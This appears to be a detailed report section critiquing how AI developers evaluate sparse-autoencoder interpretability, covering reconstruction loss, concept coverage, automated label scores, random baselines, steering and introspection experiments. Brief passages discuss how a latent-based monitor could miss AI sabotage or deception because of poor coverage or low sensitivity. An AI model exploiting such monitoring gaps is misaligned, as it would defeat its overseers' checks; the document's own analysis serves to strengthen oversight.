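The original model has $C = 1$ and a loss of 2.0. A model that matches the reconstruction has $L(C) = 2.3$, which gives $C^{-\alpha} = 1.6$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, $C$ is about 0.095, so running on the reconstruction gives the same loss as a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $C$ is about 0.009, or less than a hundredth. The rise of 0.3 and the 97% are the same in both cases, even though the equivalent compute differs by a factor of about ten.

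When Gao and colleagues substituted OpenAI's dictionary into GPT-4, the loss corresponded to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In a footnote, they report a loss recovered of 98.2% for the same dictionary. A reader who saw only the 98.2% would conclude that the dictionary missed almost nothing.

The 10% figure compares training compute, so it doesn't mean that the dictionary captures 10% of GPT-4 or that the other 90% of the model is a mystery. Returns to compute diminish, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still predict text fairly well. The figure also describes a substitution at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. Substituting dictionaries at every layer would probably do more damage, since the errors could build up from one layer to the next. Equal average loss also doesn't imply equal abilities, because the errors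 might fall mostly on difficult tokens, such as the steps of a calculation, and leave predictions of common words unaffected.

Developers can publish the compute-equivalent figure without revealing much, because it is a ratio and doesn't disclose the model's loss or training compute. Readers have to trust the developer's curve, but the developer could help by stating how many models it used to fit the curve and whether the figure falls within the range of those models or depends on extrapolation. A developer without such a curve could publish only the rise in loss, though the invented example shows that 0.3 by itself means little to an outsider.

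An average loss can also hide changes that cancel out. If the reconstruction makes the model worse on some tokens and luckily better on others, the average may barely move. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the original model's predicted probabilities, $p$, with the altered model's, $q$, across all possible next tokens $v$:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

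This is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical, and lucky improvements can't offset the damage.

The text of Templeton and colleagues' paper gives no downstream loss in any form for any of the three Claude dictionaries. The "loss" it describes as falling with compute is the dictionary's own training loss. That loss is a fair guide for choosing dictionary sizes, and according to the paper, low values tend to go with interpretable features. But it doesn't show how well Claude would predict text if it had to rely on the dictionary. Downstream loss is probably the most important basic statistic the paper omits, and secrecy seems a poor reason for omitting it, since OpenAI found a way to report the equivalent for GPT-4.

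The steering experiments don't show how much of the model the dictionary captures. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and then added the error back unchanged. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of one latent, but it means that when Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, it was still using everything the dictionary had missed. Its fluent answers are therefore not evidence that it could answer fluently using the dictionary's reconstruction alone.

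A low downstream loss doesn't show that people understand the latents that produce it. Gao and colleagues tried to test both loss and understanding at once on GPT-2 small. They automatically generated explanations for the latents, in the form of short token patterns, and used them to predict how active each latent should be. They then ran the model on those predicted values. It did better than simple statistics on pairs of adjacent tokens, and it improved with larger, sparser dictionaries. Beating those statistics is a low bar, partly because token patterns can express only very simple explanations. But the test is a good one, because a vague or wrong explanation directly makes the model perform worse.

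### Coverage of known concepts

Loss and variance are averages over ordinary text, and a dictionary can do well on them while having no latent for thousands of rarer things the model knows. Coverage measures this for a particular list:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{concepts on the list that have their own latent}}{\text{concepts on the list}}$$

Templeton and colleagues ran this check on the boroughs of London, among other lists. They first confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of the boroughs and, for many of them, dozens of individual streets. They then searched for each concept's latent with prompts, as with the bridge feature, and kept the five latents most active on the final token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept. A latent explained as representing mid-twentieth-century physicists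 "such as" Richard Feynman would not count as a Feynman latent, but one whose explanation said "especially" Richard Feynman would just barely pass.

Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in the largest dictionary, or roughly 19 of the 32. Publishing this result was valuable because it is unflattering and outsiders had no way to discover it. It may be a slight undercount, because a borough's latent could have ranked just outside the top five or received a poor explanation. The model may also represent some boroughs through combinations of latents. For example, the paper suggests that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City. A missing latent therefore shows that nobody can read the borough off a single label, but the reconstruction may still contain the information.

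They then checked which concepts were missing among 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The main factor was how often the concept's name appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. For all three dictionaries, the chance of a concept having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. In the largest dictionary, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents to have an even chance of a latent, about 85 times as many as the largest one had.

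Anthropic's count of dead latents also looks less reliable as a result, since some of them may work properly but represent rare concepts. A latent that activated on average once in 12 million tokens would have about a 43% chance of never activating during the 10-million-token test.

Gao and colleagues measured coverage differently. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on matters such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a passage, or whether a person is a journalist. For each task they fitted a very simple classifier to every latent in turn and kept the best result:

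$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \text{average of } -\big[\,y \ln \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\ln(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b))\,\big]$$

Here $z_i$ is latent $i$'s value before the dictionary drops all but the strongest latents, $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A low score means that one latent is nearly enough to predict the answer. On GPT-4, the dictionaries' latents did better on this test than the raw dimensions of the residual stream. Their scores also improved during training, even though the training didn't use these tasks.

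This method takes little compute and needs no human judgment about labels. But Gao and colleagues describe the scores as quite noisy, and acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features a model should have. A search through 16 million latents for the best match will also find some matches by chance, so developers should compute the score on examples they didn't use to choose the latent. Whichever method a developer uses, it should fix the list of concepts before looking at the dictionary. Otherwise it could choose concepts the dictionary happens to cover well, just as it could choose to show only good features.

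Coverage matters most when a developer reports that it did not find something. If researchers see no active latent for sabotage when they check a model's answer, that is reassuring only if the dictionary has a latent for that kind of sabotage. A dictionary that lacks two-fifths of London's boroughs could easily lack that latent too, because the most worrying plans may be much rarer in ordinary text than the missing boroughs. Scaling up the same method looks unrealistic, since Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all of Sonnet's features, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

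## Check the interpretability scores and their baselines

A dictionary that reconstructs a model well may still have many latents nobody can label. Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to check, so developers have language models write the labels and grade them, which produces an automated interpretability score. Even dictionaries that researchers forced to stay close to their random starting point have reached 0.87 out of 1.

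### How a label gets its score

The usual scoring procedure goes back to work at OpenAI in 2023. Researchers run text through the model and collect passages that activate a latent. A language model reads some of these passages and writes a short explanation, such as "mentions of bridges". A second language model uses only that explanation to predict how active the latent will be on each token of some held-out text. The researchers compare these predictions with the real activations.

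OpenAI's version made the comparison with a correlation. Here is an invented example with five tokens:

| Token | the | old | suspension | bridge | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation, $a_t$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted activation, $s_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}} = \frac{56}{\sqrt{51.2 \times 80}} = 0.875$$

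A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. This one misses "suspension" completely and still gets 0.875.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now use yes-or-no tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In "detection", the grading model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In "fuzzing", the researchers mark certain tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether those are the activating ones. Guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no test but about 0 when the score is a correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a score of 0.6 could be respectable or poor depending on the method.

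Templeton and colleagues used the explain-and-predict method to compare random features with random neurons. For the first four features they discuss, they instead had Claude 3 Opus grade how well a written description fitted each activation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). A 1 meant the feature was related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text. A 2 meant it was loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it.

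The strongest activations all matched the descriptions well, but the match got worse as the activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues aren't too concerned, because they expect very weak activations to mean little and the strongest ones to affect the model's behaviour most. They may be right, but a score based only on the strongest passages will overstate how well a description fits the latent's ordinary activity, so a paper should state which range it tested. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in plain neurons. Ignoring all activations below a threshold made the neurons easier to interpret, and at a high enough threshold they scored about as well as the smallest dictionaries.

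Ameisen and colleagues used two further tests, a sorting test and a contrastive test, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In the sorting test, a language model sees passages that activate each of two features, then decides which feature another passage belongs to. In the contrastive test, it sees two similar prompts that differ in a particular way and decides which one activates the feature. Sorting is probably easier, since a feature for bridges is hard to confuse with one for French verbs even if its label is much too broad. The contrastive test could be hard if the prompts are similar enough. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results in that update like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting, and Ameisen and colleagues say they still rely heavily on subjective judgment.

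### A label can be accurate and still miss most of the concept

Suppose a latent is labelled "mentions of bridges", and a researcher checks it on 100,000 passages:

| | Mentions a bridge | Doesn't mention one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Latent inactive | 902 | 98,998 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{98}{100} = 98\% \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{98}{1{,}000} = 9.8\%$$

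Anyone browsing the active passages would see an almost perfect bridge feature, although the latent misses nine bridges out of ten. (Statisticians call the first figure precision and use "specificity" for the share of bridge-free passages on which the latent stays inactive, so a paper should print its formula.)

The 0-to-3 rubric can't detect this problem because the grader only sees text that activates the feature. Tests that include inactive text may do little better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested each latent on 50 sequences that activate it and 50 random ones that don't. If the bridge latent were tested this way, a grader who correctly applied the label would get about 49 of the 50 active sequences right. Fewer than 1% of the inactive sequences mention a bridge, so the grader would also get nearly all of those right. The expected score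 is about 98.5%, even though sensitivity is below 10%.

Low sensitivity, like poor coverage, makes a latent's inactivity weaker evidence that the concept is absent. A monitor that relied on a "deception" latent with the same figures would miss about nine in ten cases of deception.

Templeton and colleagues say they found it harder to quantify sensitivity rigorously across many features, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and partly because a feature may represent something narrower than its label. For example, a latent for bridges in travel writing should stay inactive on an engineering manual, so a low result would show only that the label is too broad. They expect this problem to get worse with more abstract features and left further work on it for later. A rough check would still be useful. For concrete concepts, a developer could report how often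 the latent is active on text that somebody else had already sorted by topic.

### Publish more than an average

In 2023, OpenAI released an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model. Readers could plot the whole distribution of scores, look up the neurons that scored badly, and check a suspicious score by running the model themselves.

An average score doesn't show how many latents have useless labels. Suppose every latent in one dictionary scores 0.8 on a balanced yes-or-no test, while in another, 60% score 1.0 and 40% score 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Both dictionaries average 0.8, but the second would have millions of useless labels if it were as large as Anthropic's.

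The papers on Claude fall well short of the GPT-2 XL release:

| Publication | Latents or neurons scored | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 XL release | Every neuron | An explanation and a score for each |
| Templeton and colleagues | Four chosen features | Plots of how often each grade occurred at each activation strength |
| Templeton and colleagues | 100 random features and 100 random neurons | Plots, and a statement that the features did significantly better on average |
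| Ameisen and colleagues | Dictionaries of several sizes, and neurons | Plots of the two test scores |

Neither Claude paper's description of these tests mentions a downloadable list of scores for individual latents. Gao and colleagues ran their test of explanations on GPT-2 small, so it provides no scores for GPT-4's latents.

Templeton and colleagues could easily have printed all 200 of their scores. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a list of latent numbers and scores, though explanations might occasionally reveal something sensitive. Readers could also use the list to choose their own pass mark. Ameisen and colleagues show 50 randomly sampled features from each of the two models they studied, which is useful, but readers have to judge the features for themselves.

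### Why a score needs a baseline

Neurons are a weak baseline because a dictionary can score higher than they do without having found anything the model learned during training. A stronger check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network.

Heap and colleagues took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In some versions they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start). They also tested Pythia's original weights from before training. As a control, they used the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so "bridge" started as a different vector each time it appeared.

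Heap and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on each version. Most had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 latents active per token. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to write the explanations and perform the fuzzing test. They measured its performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect grader gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

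On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues plot these scores by layer and give no overall average for each version. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its scores. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which suggests that scale may not fix the problem, although the largest model was still small by commercial standards.

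A random network can score well because it turns the word "bridge" into similar vectors each time, and a dictionary can learn a latent for them. The label "the word bridge" would be accurate, but the high score would not be evidence that the network had learned something about bridges. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary might be faithfully describing a simple computation, since even a random network may preserve structure already in the text.

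They also found a measure that did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated how its total activation was divided among different tokens, and took the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \ln q_v$$

Here $q_v$ is token $v$'s share of the latent's total activation across its strongest examples. A latent that activates only on "bridge" has $H = 0$, while one that activates equally on eight tokens has $H = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In random models, entropy tended to be lower and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the control also had high entropy and its labels were close to useless. A developer should report both measures, since a latent that responds to many different words and still has an accurate label is harder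 to dismiss as a simple word detector.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the dictionary random instead. They first tested ordinary dictionaries on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave the dictionaries the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of at least one latent (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

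In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 features even though it explained about 67% of the variance.

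Anthropic reported that its dictionaries explained at least 65% of variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. The synthetic test doesn't establish that they found under a tenth of the true features, because the synthetic features switched on independently, which real features probably don't, and Anthropic used a different type of dictionary. TopK's better result isn't strong evidence about GPT-4 either. Korznikov and colleagues think this advantage comes from the simple synthetic setup, because TopK dictionaries with random parts also came close to fully trained ones on real activations.

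Those tests used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. One baseline froze the decoder directions at random values. Another froze the encoder weights, which determine what text activates each latent. A third, called "soft-frozen", let training adjust each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 random live latents from each dictionary and then took the yes-or-no test. In the main result, its accuracy was 0.87 for the soft-frozen baseline and 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained dictionary 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something (such as the country a city is in) without altering others.

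The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, though. Its encoder could still learn freely, and its decoder directions could move more than a cosine of 0.8 suggests. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, but training under the restriction could raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has almost no chance of being able to align *exactly* with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out substantial learning. When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

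*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compares a trained dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the smallest Gemma 2 model with two damaged versions. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent activated on the same text as before but was paired with the wrong direction. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the average number of active latents about the same.

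| Test | Trained dictionary | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Predicting a concept from five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on the interpretability score because the score depends only on when latents activate, so a baseline with a restricted decoder and a free encoder could be expected to score well. The baseline still shows that a good interpretability score is not evidence that the decoder directions are right, which matters for any paper that uses those directions to change the model's behaviour.

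The fully random dictionary scored about 0.10 lower, so the interpretability score does measure something. But the gap was small, and a reader who saw only the 0.694 might think the dictionary was mediocre but had learned a fair amount.

### How precise the scores are

Chanin's main aim was to audit SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin checked whether scores on six measures of quality stay similar when the tests are repeated, improve as a dictionary trains, distinguish between dictionaries, and agree with the truth on synthetic data.

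Two of the six failed badly. Both switch off selected latents and measure the effect on simple classifiers. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether this harms the intended classifier more than others, and Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether it removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained. Even at its standard setting of 10 latents, Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 imperfect ones on the synthetic data.

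The automated interpretability score was fairly repeatable. On a dictionary with about 65,000 latents, five runs with 1,000 random latents each averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. Chanin's formula for the smallest reliable difference between two single runs gives

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

A developer who reports an improvement from 0.84 to 0.85 after one run of each dictionary has therefore given very little evidence that the second is better. Scores are even noisier with smaller samples. With 200 latents, Chanin found a standard deviation of about 0.010, so two equally good dictionaries could easily differ by nearly 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 latents and ran their interpretability test once. If their test was about as noisy, we can't tell from their results of 0.87 and 0.90 whether full training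 helped a little or not at all.

Scores also depend on the evaluation settings. The dictionary that scored 0.790 in the comparison above scored 0.820 when Chanin used the standard sample of 1,000 latents. A paper should state its sample size and grading model, and readers shouldn't compare its score with one from a different setup.

A score can also be repeatable without being valid. Chanin could not compare the interpretability score with the truth, because the test needs natural language and synthetic features have none. The score also wasn't among the few measures that could be used to tell four similar dictionaries apart with confidence. The best measure overall was a version of the concept-prediction test that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even it had difficulty separating close variants.

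### How far this applies to Claude and GPT-4

All three studies used open-weight models with at most about 8 billion parameters. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained had 73,728 or 131,072 latents, compared with over 33 million in Anthropic's largest. So these results don't show that Claude's features are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not a rejection of the method itself.

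Anthropic's best reply is to point to individual features that a random network would be very unlikely to produce. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in images. Another feature responds to division by zero and to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the typos in English prose that Templeton and colleagues tried. A feature that only detects particular tokens couldn't do this. However, these examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how many of the other features are simple word detectors.

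Newer tests only partly solve the problem. Token entropy distinguished trained models from random ones, but Heap and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly measure abstractness. Causal editing identified both of Chanin's damaged dictionaries but didn't distinguish the soft-frozen baseline from a fully trained dictionary. The sorting and contrastive tests might do better. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoders with neurons and with transcoders trained on one layer at a time, but they don't describe a comparison with a random dictionary or network.

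Anthropic and OpenAI could run those comparisons on their own models. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data as the real dictionary, repeating the tests with several random seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each one. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on a single Nvidia A100 chip. A baseline for a dictionary with 33 million latents would take far more compute, but a developer could start with its smallest dictionary and publish both sets of scores without revealing the model's size or weights.

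## Check claims that a feature causes a behaviour

How active a feature is is a poor guide to how much it affects the output. Templeton and colleagues analysed two prompts in detail and found that a feature's activity had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the effect of switching it off. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the Los Angeles Lakers feature was among the five that mattered most for the answer but only the 70th most active. Steering is one way to test for an effect directly.

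### How a steering experiment works

The researchers record the model's normal reply to a prompt, then hold one latent at a chosen value and run the prompt again. Let $m_i$ be the highest activation of latent $i$ on the dictionary's training text, and let $s$ be the steering strength. In the method that Templeton and colleagues used, the activation vector at every token becomes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(s\,m_i - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

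On the training text, the latent's activation always lies between 0 and $m_i$. If a prompt has nothing to do with bridges, the bridge latent's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero, so a strength of 10 pushes the model ten times as far as the latent's strongest natural activation would.

Negative strengths are even less natural, because a latent's activation can't fall below zero on its own. If a latent is at its maximum, switching it off subtracts $m_i\mathbf{d}_i$, while clamping it to −5 times its maximum subtracts six times as much. An experiment at −5 therefore doesn't show what would happen if the latent were switched off.

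Templeton and colleagues found they typically had to set features outside their natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept usually activates several related features at once, whereas steering changes only one. That is plausible, but the same result would also be expected if the feature had little influence on ordinary replies. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

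A reader therefore needs to know the strength first, then how many features and prompts the researchers tried, and on what share of them the effect appeared. If an effect occurs on one prompt in twenty, someone who tries twenty prompts has about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

As a control, the researchers can steer the model equally far along a random direction or the direction of an unrelated feature, and count how often the same behaviour appears. They should also test the steered model on ordinary tasks. Steering is not a successful safety intervention if it prevents insecure code only by leaving the model unable to write code at all. If the researchers claim that the dictionary is useful for steering, they should compare the results with those of a simpler method.

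### The bridge and the code errors

The code-error feature got a more varied set of tests than the more famous bridge example. In the first, the prompt was an error-free Python session containing a function for adding two numbers. With the feature at 3 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet continued the session with an error message.

The second prompt contained a real bug, a variable misspelled as "rihgt". With the feature set to −5 times its maximum, the model ignored the bug and gave the answer the correct code would have produced. When the researchers also added an extra Python prompt symbol at the end, the model rewrote the function without the misspelling. Templeton and colleagues call this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt, but they argue that the fact it happens at all suggests a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding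 of bugs.

| What a reader needs | Bridge feature | Code-error feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, relative to the maximum | 10 | 3 and −5 |
| Number of features and prompts tried | Not stated | Not stated |
| Share of prompts with the effect | Not stated | Not stated; one effect described as delicate |
| Random or unrelated direction | Not reported | Not reported |
| Damage to general performance | Only the general warning about extreme strengths | The same |
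| Comparison with a simpler method | Not reported | Yes, informally |

The missing control matters less for the bridge, because hardly anyone would expect a random push to make Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply itself is good evidence that this direction has something to do with the bridge. The error message is less distinctive, because an error is one of only a few likely continuations of a Python session. A random push that merely disrupted the model might sometimes produce one. The corrected function is harder to explain that way, but it is the result that depends on the exact prompt, and "delicate" could mean that it worked on half of the variations or on only one.

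### The comparison with simpler directions

The steering directions that Templeton and colleagues built from a handful of examples need no dictionary. For each concept, they took one or two texts that involved it and one or two that didn't, and subtracted the average activations:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{with concept}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{without concept}}$$

They then added multiples of $\mathbf{v}$ to the model's activations and adjusted the strength by hand until the output changed but still made sense. This worked about as well as steering with the feature for two of seven concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including code errors and sycophancy, only the feature steered the model usefully.

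The seven-to-two result is not a clear win for features. The researchers chose these seven concepts because feature steering had already succeeded on them, so the simpler method could at best tie. Suppose each method works on half of all concepts, independently of the other. If someone picks seven concepts on which features work, the simpler method will succeed on two or fewer about 23% of the time, even though the methods are equally good.

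The researchers disclose how they chose the cases and warn that the result applies only when very few examples are available. With more examples, they write, simpler methods might do as well as features or better. They think the main advantage of a dictionary is that it can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't test it, since the researchers had already named all seven concepts.

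### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, the same week as the paper, Anthropic let anyone on its website use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic claimed in its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, that the model's replies to most queries mention the bridge, even when it isn't relevant. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

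Unusually, outsiders could test a steering claim about a closed model on prompts they chose themselves. If someone tried 50 everyday questions and 45 of the replies mentioned the bridge, they could estimate the rate for such questions at roughly 79% to 96%, without access to any weights or activations. They could also see how steering affected the model's usefulness. The blogger Willison (2024) posted a recipe in which the model recommends pouring melted chocolate over the bridge. Below the recipe is the site's warning that users should not expect "reasonable" responses.

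The demonstration was still a narrow disclosure. It lasted 24 hours and covered one feature that Anthropic had picked, and the announcement doesn't give the steering strength or a measured hit rate. Users couldn't test a random direction for comparison. They also had to trust Anthropic's statement that it used neither a hidden instruction nor extra training, since a model told to be obsessed with the bridge might write much the same replies.

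Even so, it was a good idea, and a developer could extend it without revealing much about the model. The developer could offer ten harmless features, some chosen at random, let users adjust their strength, and include a random direction as a control.

### Experiments that report a hit rate

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), which Anthropic released in October, provides many of the numbers that the 2024 paper left out. Lindsey tested whether Claude models can report a change to their own activations. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into it, then asked whether it detected one.

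Lindsey chose 50 words at random, recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {word}", and subtracted the average for other words. The injected directions were these differences, not directions from a sparse autoencoder. A strength of 2 means twice the difference, so it isn't comparable with the multiples of a latent's maximum in the bridge experiment. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply counted as a hit only if the tested model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly.

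| Test on Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | About 20% hits |
| Nothing injected | 0 false reports in 100 trials |
| Random direction injected, at a much greater strength | Reported as a thought in 9 of 100 trials |
| Same question, but the model may choose its own topic if it detects nothing | 18% of 50 trials |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with a concept injected | 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness |

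Lindsey describes the opening examples as intentionally cherry-picked, since their prompts and strengths were not chosen at random. The paper also gives the hit rate, so readers know that most attempts don't look like those examples.

Lindsey also tested a more mundane explanation, that injecting any concept makes the model more likely to answer "yes". Injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no" produced no increase in "yes" answers. The 18% result addresses another possibility, that the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the word.

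The 20% rate is probably slightly too high, because Lindsey searched over layers and strengths and reported the best combination. Testing new words at a layer and strength fixed in advance would give a fairer estimate. If the rate came from one trial per word, the 95% confidence interval would be wide, about 11% to 33%. Zero false reports in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-report rate of up to about 4%.

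The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the definition of a hit. Without an explanation of the experiment, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 4% of the replies gave any sign that the model had recognized the injection. Counting every "yes" as a hit would have made this look like a strong result.

Outsiders can't rerun the test on Claude, but they can run it on other models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated it in large open-source models. They found that the models could often detect that something was abnormal but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and that their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, Lindsey found that on trials with no injection, the most common false answers from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained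 to avoid refusals were "apple" and "elephant".

Some correct answers could therefore be lucky guesses, and a hit rate for each word would help readers judge how many. Guessing is unlikely to explain them all, though, since Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, follows up the original work. It reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts, which makes it less likely that the original result depended on one lucky wording. However, Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check.

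### Why an effect may not identify its cause

A steering effect can be reliable, specific and better than every baseline, and it can still be unclear what the researchers changed. Suppose the model uses two separate directions, $\mathbf{u}$ for famous landmarks and $\mathbf{v}$ for San Francisco, and that the dictionary has merged them into one latent:

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.6\,\mathbf{u} + 0.8\,\mathbf{v} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \mathbf{x} + 10\,\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{x} + 6\,\mathbf{u} + 8\,\mathbf{v}$$

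Both sides are the same vector, so the model responds identically whether we describe the push as "more Golden Gate Bridge" or as "more landmark and more San Francisco". Steering along $\mathbf{d}$ alone therefore can't show which description matches the model's computation. The claim that the model has a single bridge feature depends on the assumption that the dictionary has found the units the model really uses.

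Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions, which is economists' term for the conditions under which data support a causal conclusion. In steering, these are the conditions under which the change in output shows that the proposed mechanism caused it. Lin and Liu accept that steering can show that a feature is causally relevant, but not that the feature is a basic unit or that the dictionary is the right way to divide up the model.

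They cite empirical evidence for this worry. Makelov and colleagues (2024) changed a model's behaviour by pushing along what appeared to be the correct direction, then got the same change by pushing along a perpendicular one. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, and that the larger dictionary's features could often be broken down further. If the units depend on the dictionary's size, it is hard to argue that any one dictionary has found the model's own units.

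Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers, including those on the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, disclosed such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as a steering effect or an interpretability score as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions the claim needed. Only two clearly made the distinction, and both were about how these methods fail.

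This audit had a single coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts are not estimates for the field, as they acknowledge. They then had two people code 30 papers independently, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
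|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it offer a test that could prove it wrong? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it substitute a validation measure for assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders agreed on disclosure, the most important question, for only 57% of papers, compared with the roughly 42% expected by chance. They differed over whether informal remarks about limitations count as disclosure. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a measure for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

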